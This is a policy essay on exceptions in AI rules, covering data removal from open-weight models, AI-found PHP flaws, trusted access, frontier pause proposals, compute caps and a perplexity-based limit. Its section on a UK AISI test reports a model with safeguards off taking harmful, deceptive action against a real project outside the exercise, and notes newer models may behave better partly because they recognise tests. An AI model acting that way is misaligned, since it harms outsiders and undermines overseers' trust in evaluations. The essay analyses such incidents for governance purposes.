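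The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Most of the remaining improvement probably comes from general programming skill, since someone who thoroughly understands how software works can often see how to break it. Moonshot could not have removed that skill without making the model worse at programming.

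Moonshot had a reason to put the limit inside the model. On 4 November it published the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Anyone can now run a copy on their own machines, where Moonshot cannot refuse a request, check an identity or close an account. Nobody can grant trusted access under these conditions.

Data removal applies the same rule to everyone, and Schelling would have recognised the appeal of that. Unlike "no gas", however, it is a matter of degree, and it weakens defenders as much as attackers. It may also be temporary, because a skilled group with the weights could train the missing material back in without Moonshot's permission and for a small part of Moonshot's budget. Data removal is therefore most useful against people who lack the skill to undo it. That is a real benefit, because a capable model would help those people most.

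### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Exceptions for defenders are meant to allow such audits. A model that refused to look for weaknesses in software could not have helped with them.

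Word of the flaws leaked early, and in the days around the release many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass attacks.

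It is unclear whether the auditors needed trusted access or could have used ordinary accounts. If ordinary accounts were enough, the case supports moderate public limits more than special access. Either way, the flaws existed before any model found them. Strict refusals by OpenAI and Google would have kept defenders from finding them with those companies' models, while an attacker could have waited for a public model such as Kimi. Refusing everyone becomes less useful as freely available models improve.

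### The test with the safeguards off

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Testing this way makes sense because refusals would hide what a model could do if someone got past them. During the test the model took harmful and deceptive action against a real software project outside the exercise. The institute found that no damage resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

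The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model, when asked separately, often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising a test.

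No amount of vetting would have prevented this. The tester was a government institute with an excellent reason for access, and nobody there wanted to attack anyone. Trusted access programmes check people, on the assumption that the danger lies in the user's intentions, but here it came from the tool. A rough equivalent in biology is the live anthrax that a Maryland laboratory sent to colleagues by mistake, though anthrax, unlike an AI system, cannot look for a way out of containment.

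The remedy is to set conditions on where the work is done as well as who does it. Researchers who switch off the safeguards could work on a network with no outside connection, as virologists work in sealed laboratories. A model may behave differently on a closed network, which would make the test a poorer guide to the real world, but for most tests the isolation seems worth that drawback.

On balance, the two events favour keeping the exception. The audits removed weaknesses from software that much of the internet depends on, and the test failure did no lasting harm. But that outcome was lucky, and one case is a poor basis for estimating the average harm from such failures. A more capable model might do damage before anybody noticed.

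### How far the comparison with weapons treaties holds

The comparison is closest at the level of a single request. Suppose somebody asks a model to find a flaw in a program and show that it is serious. A maintainer would use the answer to repair the program, but a criminal could use the same answer to break in, and could also claim to be the maintainer. The wording of the request therefore doesn't establish its purpose, just as the contents of a fermenter don't establish what it is for.

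However, a provider that runs the model on its own computers can record each request and look for patterns over weeks. A real defender tends to work on the same few systems and to report or fix the flaws they find. Someone who moves from one stranger's server to another looks different, even if each request is innocent on its own. This gives the provider something close to continuous inspection, whereas BWC members have argued since the 1990s over occasional visits to laboratories.

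The provider also keeps the model and gives trusted users only its answers, so it can end a user's access the same day if they misbehave. A vaccine institute, by contrast, permanently keeps any vial it receives, and BWC members cannot take away anthrax that another member holds.

Defenders and drug companies have reason to object when AI providers monitor their use. The logs could list unrepaired flaws in banks and hospitals, which would make them worth stealing, and a drug company may not want its research plans on someone else's servers. American officials made a similar objection in 2001 to proposed visits under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Providers can limit who reads the logs and how long they keep them, but they can't use the logs to catch misuse if nobody reads them.

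These advantages disappear if the weights become public or are stolen. A copied model needs only computers, works as well as the original, and cannot be recalled by its makers. Bacteria also multiply, but they need a laboratory, equipment and skilled people in each new place. The exception for vetted users is therefore safer than the BWC's exception for peaceful research while the provider holds the only copy, but once copies spread, its terms hardly matter. The whole arrangement depends on keeping the weights secure, which is one reason some proposals would limit the training of such models.

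## Exceptions in proposals to halt or limit frontier AI

Since October 2025, campaigners, researchers and the heads of two leading AI companies have proposed limits on which models anyone may build. None of these proposals is law. They would all still allow a good deal of AI development, and much of what they exempt depends on how they define what they forbid.

### What each proposal would still allow

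In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Weaker AI would stay legal, so most medical AI would need no exception.

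The statement did not say who would decide whether scientists agreed. An expert committee on gene editing dropped a similar condition fourteen months after the 2015 summit set it. The parallel is an inference, but it suggests experts may relax such a condition as the technology improves.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop superintelligence, published a draft treaty the following month. It would cap training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, at 10²⁴ operations, and at a tenth of that for further training of an existing model. A new international body could authorise larger runs case by case in fields it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

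In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law to slow it down. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. According to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

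Amodei's plan also includes a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which build better ones in turn. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a much stronger new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its promise, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but safety and security staff may use the model from the start.

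This is a purpose test. Its wording is very close to Britain's abandoned 1969 proposal to ban research "aimed at production" of biological weapons, although Amodei makes no comparison with such weapons. The test raises the same difficulty, because two researchers can run the same experiment with different aims.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

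OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mentions medicine and national security as reasons to keep building smarter AI. Under its proposal, a company would have to show good safeguards to cross a limit, even for a good purpose. Anything below the limit would remain lawful. Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever had similarly warned in 2023 against applying such standards to technology "far below this bar", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

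### Four likely exceptions

Governments negotiating any of these rules would probably face demands for the same few exceptions. The proposals leave most details of these exceptions open, so the table is an assessment of how each would work.

| Exception | Who would decide | Could the exempt work build the forbidden capability? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | The company, unless it has outside evaluators | Partly, because safer models are often more useful ones | Only with access to staff and computer logs |
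| Medicine | A regulator, or the company under a purpose test | Yes, if the model is a general one | The size of the run and the training data, but not later uses |
| National defence | The government that wants the model | Yes | Hardly, because the work would be secret |
| Small-scale research | Nobody, since a size limit applies automatically | Yes, if many small advances add up | The size of each run, but not the combined effect |

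Safety research has the best claim to an exemption. A waiting period is meant to give people time to study a new model, which they cannot do without using it. But training a model to find mistakes in its own code also makes it a better programmer. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, and Parekh reports that its models found a large share of them. The same skill could help an attacker. One possible compromise would let safety teams test and question a new model but require approval before they trained it further.

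A rule that exempts small-scale research may lose most of its effect. Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) for its next model by at least six weeks while continuing its other research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, it suggests that researchers can do a lot of useful work while they wait for a large training run.

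A defence exception would damage a ban on superintelligence much more than the protective exception damages the BWC. A defence laboratory can test a vaccine with a gram of anthrax, far less than an army would need for a weapon. Nobody has suggested a small, safe amount of superintelligence that would serve a defensive purpose. If the United States and China each exempted their armed forces, both could still build superintelligence. Defenders of computer networks could get much of what they need from trusted access to existing models, which requires no new training run.

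Medicine would be the hardest exception to refuse, since refusing it would harm patients. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from two months before the plan, Amodei (2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that was cured a few years later.

### A training run declared as medical research

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations, and a company wants to train a model to design drugs. The model will have 50 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and will learn from 10 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that models read. A common rule of thumb gives the computing required:

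6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is three times the cap. A thousand advanced chips could do it in about three months, so inspectors who track chips would probably notice. About a tenth of the training text is medical. The rest is ordinary writing and computer code, which the company says the model needs to reason well.

Under a purpose test, the training run is lawful if it really is for medicine. The company can show contracts with hospitals. Inspectors can see how much code is in the training data, but the company has an innocent explanation for it, as a vaccine maker does for a fermenter. A year later, the company trains the model a little more and uses it to design better AI. That breaks the rule, but the model already exists, and inspectors would have to find out what the company is using it for.

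Under a licence, the company has to persuade a regulator before the training run starts. The regulator can ask why drug design needs so much code, and can refuse without proving bad intent. It might allow the run on condition that the company tests the model at intervals, stops if it becomes good at AI research and keeps the weights at a monitored site. The regulator needs the expertise to set such conditions and the independence to refuse a company even when it cites dying patients. Britain's fertility regulator does something similar for mitochondrial donation, but it approved only 32 women in almost ten years, and an AI regulator might get that many applications in a month.

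**Under a cap without exceptions**, the run is illegal, and the inspectors only have to count operations. The company could bring the run down to the limit by reducing the model to 29 billion parameters and the text to 5.8 trillion tokens. The smaller model would probably be worse at designing drugs, and patients would lose whatever the larger one might have found. The cap would also allow another company to use 10²⁴ operations on a model meant for AI research.

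The licence works best here if there is a competent regulator. Without one, the plain cap seems safer than the purpose test, because a general model can be used for purposes other than the one its makers declared. A cap is the kind of clear line Schelling favoured. It is a less natural line than "no gas", though, because only the treaty's text makes 10²⁴ a better limit than 2 × 10²⁴.

A regulator worried about losing control of AI might approve a model trained only on genomes and proteins, because such a model would be very unlikely to become a superintelligence. But it might help somebody design a dangerous virus, so a medical exception in an AI treaty would need a separate review for biological risk.

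### Banning something nobody can identify beforehand

A ban on superintelligence forbids an outcome that nobody can be sure of predicting before a training run. Tests can show that a model outperforms everybody only after the model exists. A ban on "AI that could cause human extinction" would be even harder to enforce, because nothing short of extinction would conclusively prove that an AI could cause it.

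Weapons treaties usually forbid something that inspectors can recognise early. Nuclear inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries, restricts exports according to a missile's range and payload. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such thresholds and instead bans activities according to their purpose. This approach doesn't transfer well to AI, because a company might honestly set out to build a medical assistant and end up with something far more capable, whereas a government that makes a biological weapon knows what it is making.

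An AI rule therefore needs a proxy for the outcome, and the obvious candidates have different faults. Compute can be measured in advance, but better methods keep reducing how much of it a given capability requires. If that amount halved every year, a training run at the cap five years from now would match one that uses 32 times as much compute today.

Tests of what a model can do come closer to the real concern. But they only work after at least some of the training, and models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. Testers also have to know what to look for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new capabilities with the potential to transform society fairly soon, and wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*

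### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki's preferred yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, so a limit on capability would be a score that companies agreed not to go below.

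The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further big changes between 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity of about 2. Under his proposal, companies would agree to stop at a first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by replacing the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

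Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it also reflects improvements in efficiency. For this reason, a commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks it is "directionally much better than just compute". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

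Kaplan mainly objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would treat two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, alike because their losses are almost the same, about 0.904, even though they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

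Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning would in effect become an unwritten exception. A limit based on any other measure would likewise exempt whatever that measure missed.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate the size of this gap. Among models whose weights are public, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave in the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, though that would still be a large effect. Ivanov is not sure that they do, and companies under a cap would have a strong reason to put more effort into improvements the cap doesn't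 cover.

Comparing loss across companies is even harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own private code. They also divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim notes. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. A rule that stops training when loss falls below 0.70 would stop the second company but not the first.

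Measuring loss per character would solve the token problem, and an outside body could test every model on the same secret text. Neither change would deal with reinforcement learning. Pachocki did propose limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies may be closer than the argument suggests. Kaplan's post also raises the idea of evaluators working inside the companies, which The Rupture Brief did not find in either of OpenAI's essays.

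### Objections from both sides

Some critics think any exception will gradually widen until the ban no longer has any effect. They can point to Amodei's own description of recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, which runs from mundane uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, to models that build their successors alone. A company in a race has a strong incentive to describe its work as mundane, and good lawyers can help it make that case. If the company also decides what counts as safety research, outsiders can't easily dispute its claims.

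Häggström, who thinks the only safe course is to stop, found the 14-day promise extremely weak. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that the dangerous stage lasts six more generations of Claude, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days. Lifland is less dismissive. The AI Futures Project estimates from its modelling that a 14-day wait, repeated for every model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Lifland would lengthen the wait, cap the compute that companies spend on AI research and pause that research as soon as possible to negotiate with China. If China refused a deal, though, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

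The opposite objection is that nobody will adopt a ban without exceptions. Amodei argues that a halt would give up great benefits and let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The UN cloning talks are a warning to both camps, because nearly everyone wanted the core ban but a dispute over one exception prevented a treaty. Applying that lesson to AI is an inference. Governments have not voted on any of these proposals, so it is unclear whether opponents of a halt would refuse to join one or are only bargaining.

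James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, considers international agreements on AI premature. He draws a comparison with biological weapons, recalling that negotiators once even considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can also grow germs. He argues that blanket bans appeal to people because they spare them the hard work of identifying specific risks, and that nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting thresholds. He would rather amend existing treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. This might help against AI-designed germs, but it would not cover an AI system that escaped human control. Lewis also thought China was unwilling to discuss the risks seriously. Washington and Beijing have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents.

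Others worry about who is writing the rules. Karpf observed in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf argued in a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that outside evaluators have little effect unless they are backed by government penalties, as bank supervisors are. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this criticism, since it would let the government block a model.

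Whether such rules would entrench the leading companies depends on their form. A licence favours firms that can afford lawyers and safety teams, and a cap only on new training runs could let the leaders keep models that nobody else was allowed to build. A limit on capability could have the opposite effect, because the leaders would reach it first and have to wait while rivals caught up. Amodei's exemption for companies well behind the frontier also protects newcomers. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".
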